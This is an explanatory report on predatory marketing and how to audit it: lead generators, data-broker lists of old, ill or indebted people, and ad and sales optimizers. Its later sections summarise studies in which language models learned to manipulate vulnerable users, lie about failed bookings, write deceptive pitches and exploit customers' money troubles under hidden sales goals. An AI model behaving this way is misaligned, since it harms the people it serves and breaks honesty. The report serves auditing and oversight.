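Career Education ran schools including American InterContinental University and Colorado Technical University, and had about 35,000 students when the FTC sued it. It bought leads from more than 70 lead generators, including Sunkey, Expand, EduTrek and QuinStreet. Many of these generators had bought leads from others.

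The company's standard contract required lead generators to submit every website and ad, which the company could edit or reject, and banned any phone script it had not approved in writing. The company used these powers selectively. According to the FTC, it made Sunkey change some disclosure wording but left "Be More. Join or reenlist today" next to the form on army.com. It also approved the "this is NAVY" script and voicemail greetings from "Military Verification Services", and kept accepting leads from companies after finding that their marketing broke the contract's ban on deception.

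The company neither admitted nor denied the allegations. The FTC sent nearly all of the $30 million to former students, an average of more than $3,700 each, according to an FTC announcement that Get Out of Debt republished as *FTC Sends Nearly $30 Million in Refunds to People Tricked into Enrolling*. That is around 8,000 people, who on average got back 6% or 7% of the price of a bachelor's degree.

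The settlement's monitoring duties are more useful to someone designing a control. The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Monetary Judgment* (2019) requires Career Education to obtain the "lead path" of every lead it buys or uses, meaning each lead generator's website or call center that the person dealt with before the sale. The company must review all the material used along that path before it buys or uses the lead, and must refuse to pay if any of it is deceptive. It must also investigate complaints about lead generators and give each one in the path a copy of the order. It may not use a lead that it knows or should know was obtained by deception. The company, now called Perdoceo, must keep creating records of all this until 2039.

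This is much better than the payday loan market, where the aggregator T3Leads did not tell lenders which websites their applications came from. Refusing payment also gives lead generators a reason to clean up their practices even if no regulator finds them.

The duties still leave gaps. A lead path lists only the places where the person dealt with a lead generator, so it would omit a data broker that added an income estimate to the record. The review also depends on websites showing everyone roughly the same page and callers reading from a script. Software that wrote a different message for each visitor could produce far more text than the company could check in advance.

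The order also sets only loose limits on data that Career Education already held. It bars the company from marketing with details it got from Sunkey, EduTrek and several related firms, unless the person became a student or the same details also came from another source. Lead generators resell so much data that the second exception could cover many people.

All of these duties bind one company. Chopra wanted the FTC to publish the full list of colleges that had bought Sunkey's leads. Veterans Education Success, which petitioned the FTC in 2020 to pursue the other colleges, says the agency refused a request for the names because of its continuing legal work. Republic Report's *FTC Shuts Down For-Profit College Recruiters Posing As U.S. Military* (2018) found more than a dozen for-profit colleges listed as "Partner Schools" on old versions of army.com, but noted that this doesn't prove they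 paid for leads.

### What happened on the phone

Students whose details were collected honestly could also face high-pressure sales tactics. In 2010, GAO investigators entered the details of four invented students on two websites that match people with colleges. Calls began within five minutes. One student received more than 180 in a month, and some calls came as late as 11 p.m.

The investigators also posed as applicants at 15 for-profit colleges, and staff at every one of them said something deceptive or questionable. One recruiter said that barbers could earn $150,000 to $250,000 a year, when nine in ten made less than $43,000. Staff at four colleges encouraged applicants to lie on their financial aid forms. Some applicants got good advice, such as not to borrow more than they needed. GAO had not picked the colleges at random and warned that the results could not be extended to the whole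 industry. It reissued the testimony in November 2010 with more precise wording for some examples.

The Senate inquiry obtained the training documents behind such calls. In one, ITT Technical Institute, a chain with more than 100 campuses, told recruiters to "Poke the pain a bit" and to remind people what life would be like without a degree (HuffPost, 2011). Other materials taught recruiters "to locate and push on pain in students' lives" (Common Dreams, 2012). ITT also had a guide called the Pain Funnel. The recruiter who devised it submitted it for an award, explaining that it could bring a prospect "to their inner child", a state in which they would agree to enroll. *Explosive for-profit school report details horrific exploitation* (Bruenig, 2012) quotes the passage from the Senate report.

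The industry's trade association said the report "twists the facts to fit a narrative", and the committee's Republicans complained that it left out their input, according to the Los Angeles Times' *For-profit colleges slammed in Democratic Senate staff report* (2012). Westwood (2012), a college company under investigation, wrote that the selected documents gave an "incomplete and skewed picture" and that the committee had called no witnesses to represent satisfied graduates.

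They have a point about the documents, which show how companies trained recruiters but not how often recruiters followed that training, or how many people enrolled because of it. But one technique had a name and its inventor entered it for an award, so it is hard to dismiss as a few words taken out of context. The staffing figures also don't depend on which quotations were chosen. The Senate HELP Committee found that in 2010 the 30 companies employed 35,202 recruiters and 3,512 career services staff, or about ten recruiters for each person helping students find work.

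The Pain Funnel also shows a limit of data-access controls. Recruiters could learn that someone was ashamed of their job or worried about their children by asking them, without a broker's file. A rule that kept such facts out of leads would have made it harder to choose whom to call, but no harder to find out what troubled the person during the call.

### Whether students gained

The deception would have done much less harm if the colleges had left most of these students better off. The Senate HELP Committee's *For-Profit College Investigation* reported that 54% of the more than one million students who started at the companies it examined between 2008 and 2009 had withdrawn by mid-2010. It argued that these students faced high loan payments without a matching rise in earning power. Kutz told the Senate that borrowers from for-profit colleges were more likely to default than those from other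 colleges.

Defenders of for-profit colleges reply that these colleges serve people whom other colleges turn away or can't accommodate. Many for-profits admit anyone who applies, and they offer online courses, flexible hours and year-round classes. Their students might well drop out and default more often wherever they studied. This is a good objection to raw comparisons of default rates, which can't separate a college's effect from differences among the students it enrolls. A fair test of the effect on earnings has to compare similar students at different kinds of college.

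The difference in price is harder to explain by who enrolls. GAO found a for-profit college charging $14,000 for a massage therapy certificate that cost $520 at a local community college. Whatever the student's background, the more expensive certificate would have to raise their total earnings by $13,480 more than the cheaper one to make up the difference. Community colleges generally admit all applicants too, so open admission doesn't explain why someone should pay about 27 times as much. Prices at private nonprofit colleges were much closer to those at the for-profits.

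The evidence of harm is strongest for students whom a recruiter steered away from a cheap public course nearby, and weaker for those who had no such option. People hoping to enlist may have lost a military career, a loss Chopra thought substantial but difficult to quantify.

### Why the buyer had to answer for its suppliers

In a case that ended in a settlement, the FTC argued that Career Education was responsible for its lead generators' conduct, though it did not accuse the company of building the fake recruitment sites itself. It said the lead generators had acted on the company's behalf and for its benefit, and that the company had the power to stop them and knew or should have known what they were doing. Career Education had read the scripts, and its telemarketers had heard from people who believed the military had recommended the college. The company had also seen QuinStreet settle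 over GIBill.com in 2012, yet kept buying leads from Sunkey, which did much the same thing.

Career Education's contract let it reject bad marketing, and that right became evidence against it, so another college might decide that it was safer to have no right of review. Federal telemarketing rules partly guard against this, because a company that supports an illegal caller is liable if it "consciously avoids knowing" about the violation. But a regulator still has to prove that the company deliberately avoided finding out.

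The courts put more of the burden on the company in the EduTrek case. EduTrek argued that it only passed on information and sold nothing itself, and that people had agreed to be called when they left their details on websites. Judge Brennan, writing for the federal appeals court in Chicago, rejected both arguments in *Federal Trade Commission v. Day Pacer LLC, et al* (2025). If lead generators were exempt, he wrote, any company could set up a sister firm to make its illegal calls. Consent had to be in writing and name the party that would call, and EduTrek had to prove it had such consent.

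EduTrek supplied 11.3 million web links as proof that people had consented to its calls. The FTC tested 750, and every one led to a blank page or to a page that showed no such consent. If those 750 were a random sample, it is very unlikely that more than about 0.4% of all the links were valid. EduTrek said the FTC had opened the links incorrectly, but it produced no screenshots or copies of its own. A control that requires companies to keep proof of consent should therefore also require someone to test a sample of it, which was not hard in this case.

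The court also held that EduTrek was liable if it should have known its calls were illegal, whatever its managers believed. EduTrek had plenty of warning, because colleges had complained and EducationDynamics, a major buyer of leads, had refused to deal with it over doubts about how its source websites obtained consent. A careful buyer could therefore spot the problem, but Career Education went on using EduTrek.

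The appeals court upheld the companies' liability in January 2025 but sent the $28.6 million penalty back to the lower court, which had not considered their ability to pay, among other things. The Supreme Court declined to hear the companies' appeal on October 6, 2025, according to the docket for *Day Pacer LLC, et al., Petitioners v. Federal Trade Commission* (2025).

Regulators also have a practical reason to pursue the companies that buy leads, because the sellers can dissolve or be unable to pay. When the FTC began investigating EduTrek in 2016, one of its managers replied that the company had dissolved, without mentioning that Day Pacer was running the same business from the same address. After the FTC sued, the owners' circle set up two more telemarketing companies. Expand had to pay only $360,000 of a $90.2 million judgment, according to ABC Action News' *FTC hits online job site Gigats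 with $90M judgement in Florida court*, and Sunkey and Fanmail, which could not pay their $12.1 million in penalties, gave up their web addresses instead. A college needs government approval to receive student aid, so it can't easily dissolve and reopen under another name, and Career Education paid its $30 million in full. Pursuing buyers would be less effective against one like Ideal Financial, which needed no such approval and worked through disposable shell companies.

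## Checking lists that sort people by age, illness or debt

Data brokers also sell lists of people who never asked for a loan, a job or a college course, but who other records suggest are old, ill or short of money. Two federal inquiries described this trade in 2013 and 2014. Neither found a broker selling to thieves, although one of the companies in the first inquiry was doing so at the time.

### How brokers build and name the lists

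For *A Review of the Data Broker Industry* (2013), the Senate Commerce Committee's majority staff asked nine companies what data they held on consumers, where it came from and who bought it. The nine included the three big credit bureaus (Equifax, Experian and TransUnion) and the marketing companies Acxiom and Epsilon. Equifax listed about 75,000 kinds of data, including whether a person used laxatives and how many whiskey drinks they had had in the past 30 days. It said it used these to build its products and did not sell them individually.

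People supplied much of the health data themselves. Every January, Epsilon mailed a survey called Shopper's Voice to about 36 million households, offering coupons and a chance to win $10,000. About 5.2 million households filled it in. Epsilon asked whether anyone at home had depression, bipolar disorder, Parkinson's disease or other conditions. Surveys of this kind told people that companies might share their answers for marketing, but generally didn't mention a data broker. Experian sold lists of people in 44 health categories, including cancer and Alzheimer's disease.

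The FTC studied nine brokers, three of which were also in the Senate inquiry, and described two ways of turning such data into a segment. A broker can combine facts about people. A "Soccer Moms" segment, for example, might contain women aged 21 to 45 who have children and recently bought sporting goods. A broker can also start with people who have already done something, such as disputing a credit card charge, work out what they have in common, and search its files for others like them. With the second method, a broker can find people likely to answer a scam letter without recording that any of them is old or confused.

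Brokers gave many segments names, and described them to buyers in some detail.

| Segment | People the broker put in it | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Hard Times | Older single people in poor city neighborhoods, mostly aged 50 to 75 | Senate Commerce Committee |
| Rural Everlasting | Single people over 66 with little education and low net worth | FTC |
| Financially Challenged | Working-age people with some of the lowest incomes, many of them single parents | FTC |
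| Timeless Traditions | Immigrants, many of retirement age, with below-average incomes | FTC |

A discount grocer or a bank opening a branch might have an honest use for a list of poor households. But some brokers' sales material pointed buyers toward selling expensive credit. Experian sold a score called ChoiceScore for finding "under-banked" people, including widows, recent immigrants and military personnel. In its brochure, Experian noted that under-banked people spent nearly $11 billion a year on services such as payday loans and check cashing. In its catalog, it suggested using the score to reach people "eager to accept direct-marketing offers".

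The data was cheap. The FTC (2014) studied nine brokers, one of which held 700 billion pieces of data. Yet the five that sold marketing products earned $196 million from those products in 2012, or less than $2 per U.S. household.

The Senate staff said they had no evidence that any of the nine companies was selling lists of poor people for improper purposes. Insurance Journal's *FTC Calls for Consumer Disclosure by Data Brokers* (2014) reports that the FTC also found no illegal activity by the nine brokers it reviewed. The Senate finding is weak evidence because the staff did not examine how buyers had used the lists. Acxiom, Experian and Epsilon refused to name their customers, and the staff had no way of knowing that Epsilon had a good deal to hide.

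### People behind on their mortgages

A "prescreened" list names people whose credit reports meet certain criteria. A credit bureau may sell one only to a company that will make everyone on it a firm offer of credit or insurance. The FTC alleged that between January 2008 and early 2010 Equifax sold more than 17,000 of these lists to a company called Direct Lending Source and its affiliates, which had no such offer to make. The lists covered millions of people and included their credit scores and whether they were 30, 60 or 90 days late on their mortgages.

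Direct Lending resold some of the lists to companies that pitched loan modification and debt relief to people in financial distress. Law enforcement had already investigated some of these companies, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Equifax settles federal case of improper sale of mortgage data*. According to MReport, the FTC said Equifax failed to investigate properly when it learned that Direct Lending was breaking Equifax's internal rules for buyers.

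The two companies together paid nearly $1.6 million, or about $94 per list. Direct Lending owed $1.2 million of this, and the FTC barred the company from using or selling prescreened lists to market debt relief. In 2011, Teletrack had paid $1.8 million to settle a similar FTC case over its sale of lists of people who had applied for payday loans and similar credit. It sold them mainly to payday lenders and subprime car lenders.

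The FTC could bring these cases because it regarded the lists as credit report data, which the Fair Credit Reporting Act protects. A list of much the same people, compiled from other data, could have been legal. Equifax also sold marketers "Aggregated FICO Scores", neighborhood credit averages of the kind Pam Dixon described to the FTC workshop. An inspector who finds a list of people in debt must therefore trace the data's source before deciding whether anyone broke this law.

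### People who answer scam letters

Between July 2008 and July 2017, employees in one unit of the marketing company Epsilon knowingly sold lists of consumers to mail fraud schemes. Epsilon admitted this in 2021 in a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors suspend a criminal charge while the company meets certain conditions. The schemes sent mass-produced letters telling people they had won a large prize, or that a psychic had prepared a service just for them, and asking for a fee. People who paid got nothing of value. According to the Justice Department's *Marketing Company Agrees to Pay $150 Million for Facilitating Elder Fraud Schemes*, the unit sold the schemes data on more than 30 million people.

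Epsilon's clients gave it records of who had bought from or donated to them. Its algorithms used these to predict who, in a database of 100 million households, was most likely to respond to a given client's mailing. Some of the data that went to the schemes came from charities and other legitimate clients, so donating to a charity could help put someone on a scammer's list. Other data came from the schemes themselves, so the records of one scam's victims helped later scams choose their targets.

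Like T3's optimizer, the algorithms could pick out vulnerable people without anyone intending to find them. The schemes that used the lists disproportionately harmed old and vulnerable people.

One Epsilon client bought nearly 100 lists and took more than $23.7 million from over 218,000 people, according to the Justice Department's *Epsilon Senior Executive and Sales Manager Both Sentenced for Selling Data*. The client defrauded more than 12,000 of them over 20 times each, and Epsilon's own data showed the repeat payments. Those payments alone would not have proved fraud, because honest catalog companies have repeat customers too. But Epsilon's staff also knew what the letters said and what people got for their money. They kept selling lists even though they knew that the authorities had arrested and convicted some of these clients or others like them.

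A jury convicted two Epsilon employees, Robert Reger and David Lytle, and a court sentenced them to ten and four years in prison, respectively. In January 2026, both asked a federal appeals court to overturn their convictions. Konieczny (2026) reports in *10th Circ. Asked To Overturn Mail Scam Fraud Convictions* that the judges questioned the government's conspiracy case against Epsilon's former business manager.

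Epsilon paid $150 million, including $127.5 million for victims. By sentencing, more than 200,000 people had received a total of $122 million. KBM Group, another marketing company, made a similar admission in 2021. The Justice Department puts the two companies' payments at $191 million, including $161 million for victims, so KBM paid about $41 million. Macromark, a broker that arranged for mailers to rent each other's lists, pleaded guilty in 2020 to conspiracy to commit wire fraud. Unlike most of the companies that sold loan applications to Ideal Financial, Epsilon and KBM were large enough to pay their victims back.

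### What brokers sell now

For *Data Brokers and the Sale of Americans' Mental Health Data* (2023), Joanne Kim of Duke University asked 37 brokers for data on people with conditions such as depression and anxiety. Of these, 26 replied and 11 were willing and able to sell. Prices ranged from $275 for a small set of aggregated records to about $100,000 for a year's subscription. The ten most engaged brokers asked what the data was for, but Kim saw no sign that they checked the answers. These were only offers, so they don't show whether the people listed were really ill.

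More recent evidence suggests the range of data hasn't narrowed. For The Markup's *Who's buying your personal data* (2026), consumers asked a major broker for their own files. The files covered how fat they were, how much they drank and how likely they were to get a mammogram. Disney and General Motors were among the buyers. Thirteen years earlier, Senate staff had found a broker recording people's weight.

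Lists of people with serious illnesses are also still on sale. In January 2026 California's privacy regulator announced a $45,000 fine for Datamasters, a Texas company that had resold the contact details of people with Alzheimer's disease, drug addiction and other conditions. The offense was failing to register as a data broker, so Datamasters could have avoided it by registering and still sold the same lists.

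### Why a list full of errors can still pay

The main objection to worrying about these lists is that broker data is often wrong. If a broker can't tell who is poor or ill, its lists aren't much help in finding those people.

These lists probably contain errors, partly because some brokers match records loosely. Jane Doe's interest in golf, for example, may end up in the file of a Jane Dae at the same address. The FTC found that brokers' contracts promised buyers little about accuracy, and that some brokers accepted no responsibility for checking their data. But SalesIntel, which sells business contacts, advertised "95% accuracy", according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *In the Matter of SalesIntel Research, Inc* (2026). That figure is a sales claim, and a broker with someone's correct phone number can still be wrong about their health or income.

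Independent tests have found much lower accuracy. *How Effective Is Third-Party Consumer Profiling?* (Neumann, Tucker and Whitfield, 2019) tested more than 90 segments from 19 brokers, covering traits such as age, gender and interests. Compared with choosing people at random, using a segment raised the chance of reaching someone with the desired trait by between 0% and 77% on average. In one test, only 42% of the people brokers had labeled as men were men, which is less accurate than random guessing. *Data Deserts and Black Boxes* (Neumann, Tucker and other colleagues, 2024) later found that brokers were less likely to have profiles of poorer people, and that the profiles they did have were less likely to be accurate.

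Brokers don't know everyone's weaknesses, and they probably miss many of the people a predatory lender would most like to reach. But an inaccurate list is still worth buying if it beats choosing people at random by enough to cover the price of the data.

Suppose an online ad costs $2 per thousand views and a segment adds $1. Without the segment, the buyer could show the ad to 50% more people for the same money, so the segment is worth buying only if it makes each view at least 50% more likely to reach the right person. Many of the segments that Neumann and colleagues tested would fail. Now suppose a letter costs 60 cents to print and mail, and a name from a list adds 10 cents. The list is worth buying if its names are at least about 17% more likely than chance to be the right people. These invented prices show why the researchers found that segments were often a poor buy except where the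 ad space itself was expensive. Where a segment costs nothing extra, as in one of The Trade Desk's modes, any improvement on chance is worth having.

For a rare trait, a list can be mostly wrong and still be profitable to use. Suppose 2% of adults have an illness, and a swindler selling a $100 fake cure persuades one in ten of the ill people who get a letter, but nobody else. Letters sent at random bring in 20 cents each on average and cost 60 cents, so the swindler loses money. If 10% of the people on a list have the illness, the list is wrong about nine names in ten, but letters to those on it bring in $1 each on average and cost 70 cents, so the swindler makes a profit.

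The accuracy studies checked whether labels such as "male" were true. They didn't test the kind of prediction Epsilon sold to mail fraudsters, which used records of people who had already sent money to predict who would send it. Such a prediction can be useful to a thief even if every label in the person's file is wrong, so the studies are least informative about the lists that did the most harm in the court cases.

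Errors can also hurt the people they are about. The FTC warned that someone with a low marketing score might see only ads for subprime credit, and would have no way to fix a score they had never heard of.

### How an inspector can recognize such a list

A list's name is the easiest part to check, but a broker can easily change it. InfoUSA, a broker that was not part of either inquiry, sold lists called "Suffering Seniors", for older people with cancer or Alzheimer's, and "Oldies but Goodies", whose members it described as "gullible". A scam artist bought the details of a 92-year-old Army veteran from InfoUSA, and thieves then raided the veteran's bank account. The New York Times reported on InfoUSA's lists in 2007, and a broker that read the story could have renamed its own lists the same day. A bland name can hide who is on a list. Nothing in the name "Mobile Mixers", for instance, shows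 that the segment contains many Latino and African-American people with low incomes. Buyers need to know what they are paying for, so the broker's description of a list is more revealing than its name.

An inspector should next ask which records put people on the list. Late mortgage payments, payday loan applications, replies to sweepstakes and answers to illness surveys are warning signs. If the broker used a model, the inspector also needs to know which clients' customers the broker used to build it. A search for fields marked "elderly" or "ill" could have missed the problem with Epsilon's lists, but asking which clients had supplied the names of past buyers would have revealed it. Inspectors can also test the list itself, for example by comparing the share of people over 75 on it with the share in the places where the listed people live.

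Source records can be incomplete. When the Senate Commerce Committee asked Acxiom for examples of websites that supplied its data, Acxiom named one that offered health insurance quotes. The website's lawyer said the website had no agreement to share data with Acxiom. Acxiom replied that it had got the site's data through another data-gathering company. Some brokers' contracts also forbid customers to mention the broker in their marketing, which makes it hard to trace a letter to the list used to send it. State registries are of limited help, since the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Accuracy of Data Broker Registration Information* (2026) warned that brokers were filing incorrect entries.

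A broker's invoices show who bought the list, and an inspector can compare those names with arrests, lawsuits and complaints. This check would have exposed some of Epsilon's clients. It would not have been enough for Equifax, which sold to a reseller, so the inspector also needs the reseller's invoices. A written vetting policy is a poor substitute for this check. Most of the companies in the Senate inquiry had one, but an alleged identity theft operation kept buying data from Court Ventures, which Experian had acquired, for almost a year after Experian's own checks.

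The strongest evidence of how a list is used is what its buyers sent to the people on it. A buyer can use the same list of people interested in diabetes to sell sugar-free food or a fake cure, so an inspector needs to see the offer. The inspector can demand copies of every mailing, and can also add invented people to the list, with addresses the inspector controls, to see what arrives. Tim Madsen's company did much the same with fake loan applications. Two decoys on one of Epsilon's lists might have received the same supposedly personal message from the same psychic. Online ads are harder to check this way because an advertiser can show each person a different version without leaving a physical copy. The inspector therefore has to make the buyer keep a copy of each version and a record of who saw it.

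## Testing whether an optimizer singles out vulnerable people

A company that uses an optimizer may never have bought a list of people in distress, so an inspector may not find one. Neither T3's optimizer nor Epsilon's algorithms needed such a list. To test such a system, an inspector has to look at whom it reaches and what happens to them. The calculations behind its choices explain why it might reach vulnerable people.

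### When a contact pays

An optimizer rewarded for profit will contact a person if

chance of a sale × profit per sale > cost of contact.

Nothing in this rule mentions age, illness or debt. Distress matters only because it can raise the chance of a sale.

To illustrate the rule with invented numbers, suppose a company can contact 100,000 people, of whom 2,000 are in distress. When contacted, 6% of the people in distress buy, compared with 0.1% of everyone else. Each sale brings in $300 of profit before the cost of contact.

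| Whom the company contacts | Cost per contact | Sales | Profit after contact costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | $0.50 | 218 | $15,400 |
| Only the 2,000 in distress | $0.50 | 120 | $35,000 |
| Everyone | $0.05 | 218 | $60,400 |
| Only the 2,000 in distress | $0.05 | 120 | $35,900 |
| Everyone, with a tailored pitch for the 2,000 | $0.05 | 278 | $78,400 |

Contacting someone in distress brings in $18 on average, compared with 30 cents for anyone else. At 50 cents a contact, the company loses an average of 20 cents on each of the 98,000 people who aren't in distress. A list of the 2,000 who are would let it skip everyone else and raise its profit by $19,600, so it could pay up to $9.80 a name. That is about 20 times what LeapLab charged non-lenders for a loan application.

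When each contact costs 5 cents, it is profitable to contact everyone, so the list no longer helps the company choose whom to contact. People in distress are still no safer. They are 2% of the population but make 55% of the purchases. An inspector who compared only how often the company contacted each group would find no difference.

The list becomes valuable again if the company can use it to change the pitch. If a message about overdue rent persuades 9% of the people in distress instead of 6%, the company makes 60 more sales and the list is worth $9 a name. So when contacting people is cheap, the data is useful mainly for deciding what to tell them, and a rule limited to mailing lists would not cover this use.

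### Finding people without a label

The company can also do without the list. Suppose it knows only who has a prepaid phone, and suppose 60% of people in distress have one, compared with 10% of everyone else. Then 11,000 people have prepaid phones, and 1,200 of them are in distress. Contacting someone with a prepaid phone brings in an average of $2.23, compared with 46 cents for someone without one. If each contact costs 50 cents, an optimizer that has worked out these averages from past sales will contact only the people with prepaid phones.

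The optimizer then reaches people in distress six times as often as others, using a field that seems unrelated to distress. Data that stands in for something else is called a proxy. This proxy is crude but, like a list full of errors, still profitable, and nearly nine in ten buyers are in distress.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, would learn to find vulnerable people. The researchers used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, and had another language model play the users and rate the replies. In one setting, the chatbot acted as a therapist for users struggling with habits such as drinking, gambling or theft. After each round, the researchers retrained the chatbot, using the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as good examples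 and the lowest-rated sixteenth as bad ones.

Some of the simulated users were "gameable", meaning they gave high ratings to a chatbot that encouraged their habit. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage those users and kept giving sensible advice to the rest. In one conversation, a model trained in this setting told a pharmacist that her plan to sell the pharmacy's medication for gambling money was "a clever one".

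In the main experiment, vulnerable users were fairly easy to identify because each user's profile described their character, including whether a therapist could easily convince them. This is much like buying a list that labels vulnerable people. The researchers then replaced the description with a favorite color, red for easily manipulated users and blue for everyone else. The model learned to exploit the users who liked red, and did so faster than before. The researchers suggest that the word "gullible" in the original descriptions may have made the model more careful.

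In another experiment, the model started with no clue about which users were gameable. It learned to tell users apart by how they responded over several turns, though not very accurately. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of conversations with the others. A rule that kept sensitive labels out of the data would not have prevented this.

Half of the users in these follow-up experiments were gameable, so the experiments don't show that a model would find an arbitrary proxy for 2% of users. No real people took part. The researchers built the gameable users to reward bad advice, and they measured satisfaction instead of sales. The study therefore shows that an optimizer can find a small exploitable group if one exists, but not how many real customers belong to such a group.

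Its results on safeguards are more directly useful to an inspector. Adding examples of safe behavior did little, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Filtering out harmful conversations helped in some settings. In a ticket-booking setting, filtering stopped the model from lying that a failed booking had gone through, but the model started talking customers out of booking instead. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language did not detect the harmful behavior. The model trained with 2% gameable users scored about the same as the untrained one, presumably because behavior that only one user in 50 sees hardly changes an average.

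*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026) repeated the exercise with 11 models and a different training method. It measured how much more each model exploited gameable users than other users. Larger models exploited gameable users less in the therapy setting, but more when acting as a general-purpose chatbot that gave advice or discussed politics.

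The difference between the therapy and advice settings came partly from the chatbot's role and partly from the clues it had. Larger models became more careful when they played a therapist and had a profile that openly described the user as vulnerable. But they were also better at noticing when a user was fishing for approval and at exploiting it. Most of the seven safety benchmarks the researchers checked failed to predict which models would do this. Some models showed no sign of the behavior before training and a good deal of it afterward. These were small models, mostly from 2023 and 2024, and half the users in every run were gameable, but it still seems right that an inspector should test the system after its training, in the job it actually does.

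### Who sees an ad on Meta

Real ad systems run on the same kind of feedback. Reuters reporter Jeff Horwitz (2025) reviewed internal documents from Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. According to the documents, people who clicked on scam ads were likely to see more of them, because Meta's system tries to show people ads that match their interests. No one at Meta needed to decide to show these people more scams, because the system treated a click on a scam ad like a click on any other ad.

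According to the documents, Meta also estimated that it showed users 15 billion scam ads with clear signs of fraud every day, and it projected that about 10% of its 2024 revenue would come from ads for scams and banned goods. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, replied that the documents "present a selective view" and that the 10% estimate was rough and included many legitimate ads. He declined to give a corrected figure. He also said that user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% over 18 months.

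Stone's objection is mainly about the size of the problem, and he doesn't appear to have disputed the feedback loop. But the article doesn't report how many more scam ads a person saw after clicking on one, or whether those who clicked were older, poorer or more desperate than other users. The article is good evidence that the system picked out people who responded to scams, but only indirect evidence that it picked out vulnerable people.

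Under the contact rule, a penalty that makes ads more expensive can protect most people but leave those in distress exposed. Meta used such a penalty. It banned advertisers only if its software was at least 95% certain that they were committing fraud, and it made advertisers it was less sure about pay more to win ad auctions. In the invented example, raising the cost of contact from 5 cents to 50 cents would stop the company from contacting the 98,000 people who are not in distress, but it would still contact all 2,000 who are. It would stop contacting them only if each contact cost more than $18. Meta's penalty may still have reduced the total harm. Stone said that tests showed a decline in scam reports, and in the example sales fall from 218 to 120. But the remaining buyers are all people in distress, so an inspector should check who still sees the ads as well as how many people do.

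Ads can also reach an uneven audience when the advertiser has chosen a balanced one. In *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads*, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2024) bought ads on Meta for real colleges. They paired each for-profit college's ad with a public college's ad and gave both the same audience, budget and schedule. Both colleges in each pair offered online degrees, and most of the colleges admitted more than half of applicants.

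Meta doesn't tell advertisers the race of an ad's viewers, but it does report their region. The researchers therefore used North Carolina voter records to build audiences of 15,000 Black and 15,000 white people, taking the Black voters from one set of regions and the white voters from another. For example, anyone in Raleigh who saw the ad had to be Black. They then swapped the regions and ran the ads again, in case the regions themselves made a difference.

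For each pair of ads, the researchers subtracted the Black share of the public college's viewers from the Black share of the for-profit college's viewers. If more Black people were online that day, or other advertisers outbid the researchers for white viewers, this would affect both ads equally and leave the difference at zero. At least 1,500 people saw each ad in the main experiments, so chance alone would seldom produce a gap of more than about 3 percentage points.

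In all six runs with plain ads showing a logo or a campus, Meta showed the for-profit college's ad to an audience with a larger share of Black viewers than the public college's ad. The difference was statistically significant in five of them. The exception was one of the two runs for American InterContinental University, which Career Education operated when the FTC sued the company. The gaps grew when the researchers used ads like the colleges' own, which showed students' faces. They also tested three colleges that had faced legal scrutiny over their marketing or recruitment. For one of them, DeVry University, the ad's audience was 52% Black, compared with 44% for the public college's ad.

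Race does not measure distress, and many of the Black people who saw these ads were presumably not vulnerable. The researchers counted views, not enrollments, and could not see which data Meta's system had used. But they ruled out the usual explanation, that the advertiser had asked for such an audience. For-profit colleges have long recruited Black students heavily, and the researchers think the system learned from that history. A system trained on who responded to past ads will tend to repeat the pattern.

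After a settlement with the Justice Department, Meta had already changed how it delivers housing, job and credit ads to reduce such gaps. The changes did not cover education ads. A control that applies only to certain kinds of ads can leave the same system producing these gaps in other kinds.

### Pitches that win sales

An optimizer can also change what it tells people. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two small language models write sales pitches for electronics sold on Amazon. Twenty simulated customers compared two pitches for the same product, and the researchers trained each model on the pitches that most customers preferred. They then checked whether the trained models' pitches contradicted the product descriptions. One pitch described a watch case as silicone, although the product description didn't mention silicone.

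El and Zou's summary pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, which makes the result look stronger than it is. The sales figure means that customers chose the trained model's pitch about 56% of the time, where 50% would be a tie. The 14% comes from a second training method, which had a slightly lower win rate. With that method, the share of misleading pitches rose from 2.28% to 2.60%, or about three more in every 1,000. El and Zou ran their check three times, and in two of those runs the trained and untrained models had exactly the same rate of misleading pitches.

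Other results in the study strengthen the finding. When El and Zou described the simulated customers by age, income and education instead of by life story, the misrepresentation rate for the same model and method rose from 2.44% to 3.58%, and the rate was higher in all three checks. For sales, misrepresentation rose in every combination of model, method and audience they tried, though some increases were small enough to be noise. The gain in persuasiveness also carried over to real people, who preferred the trained model's description in 520 of 925 comparisons.

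Every customer in this experiment saw the same pitches, so it provides no evidence that the models singled anyone out. The experiment does suggest that an inspector who compares the messages sent to different groups should also check whether those messages are true. The researchers had told the models to stick to the facts, but training on sales seems to have made the models follow that instruction less closely.

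### What newer models do with a customer's troubles

The most direct evidence on singling out comes from *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which tested 15 models, several of them released in 2026. Each model played a company's chat assistant and had a hidden instruction to sell the option it had not recommended without that instruction. For example, one assistant had to persuade an airline customer to take a $150 voucher instead of a $420 refund. When the customer mentioned that money was extremely tight, the assistant gave this as a reason to take the voucher.

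The researchers sent each question in pairs of messages that differed by one sentence. In one message the customer said that money was extremely tight, and in the other that it was not an issue. They needed the second message because a salesperson can also exploit good fortune ("since money isn't an issue, why not upgrade?"). They counted the replies that used the customer's situation as a reason or as pressure to take the company's option, with and without the hidden instruction. Their measure of targeting is

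(increase for customers short of money) − (increase for customers with enough).

Suppose the instruction raises the rate of such replies from 2% to 20% for customers short of money, and from 2% to 10% for those with enough. The targeting effect is 18 minus 8, or 10 percentage points. The effect would be zero for an assistant that pressured both groups equally.

Twelve of the 15 models used customers' distress or money troubles against them. Across the nine open models, whose weights anyone can download, the effect was 6.7 percentage points for customers who said they were very anxious and 10.4 for those short of money. The effect grew when the instruction promised the assistant points for a sale. For the newest Google Gemini model in the study, the effects were 19.4 and 21.6 percentage points, respectively.

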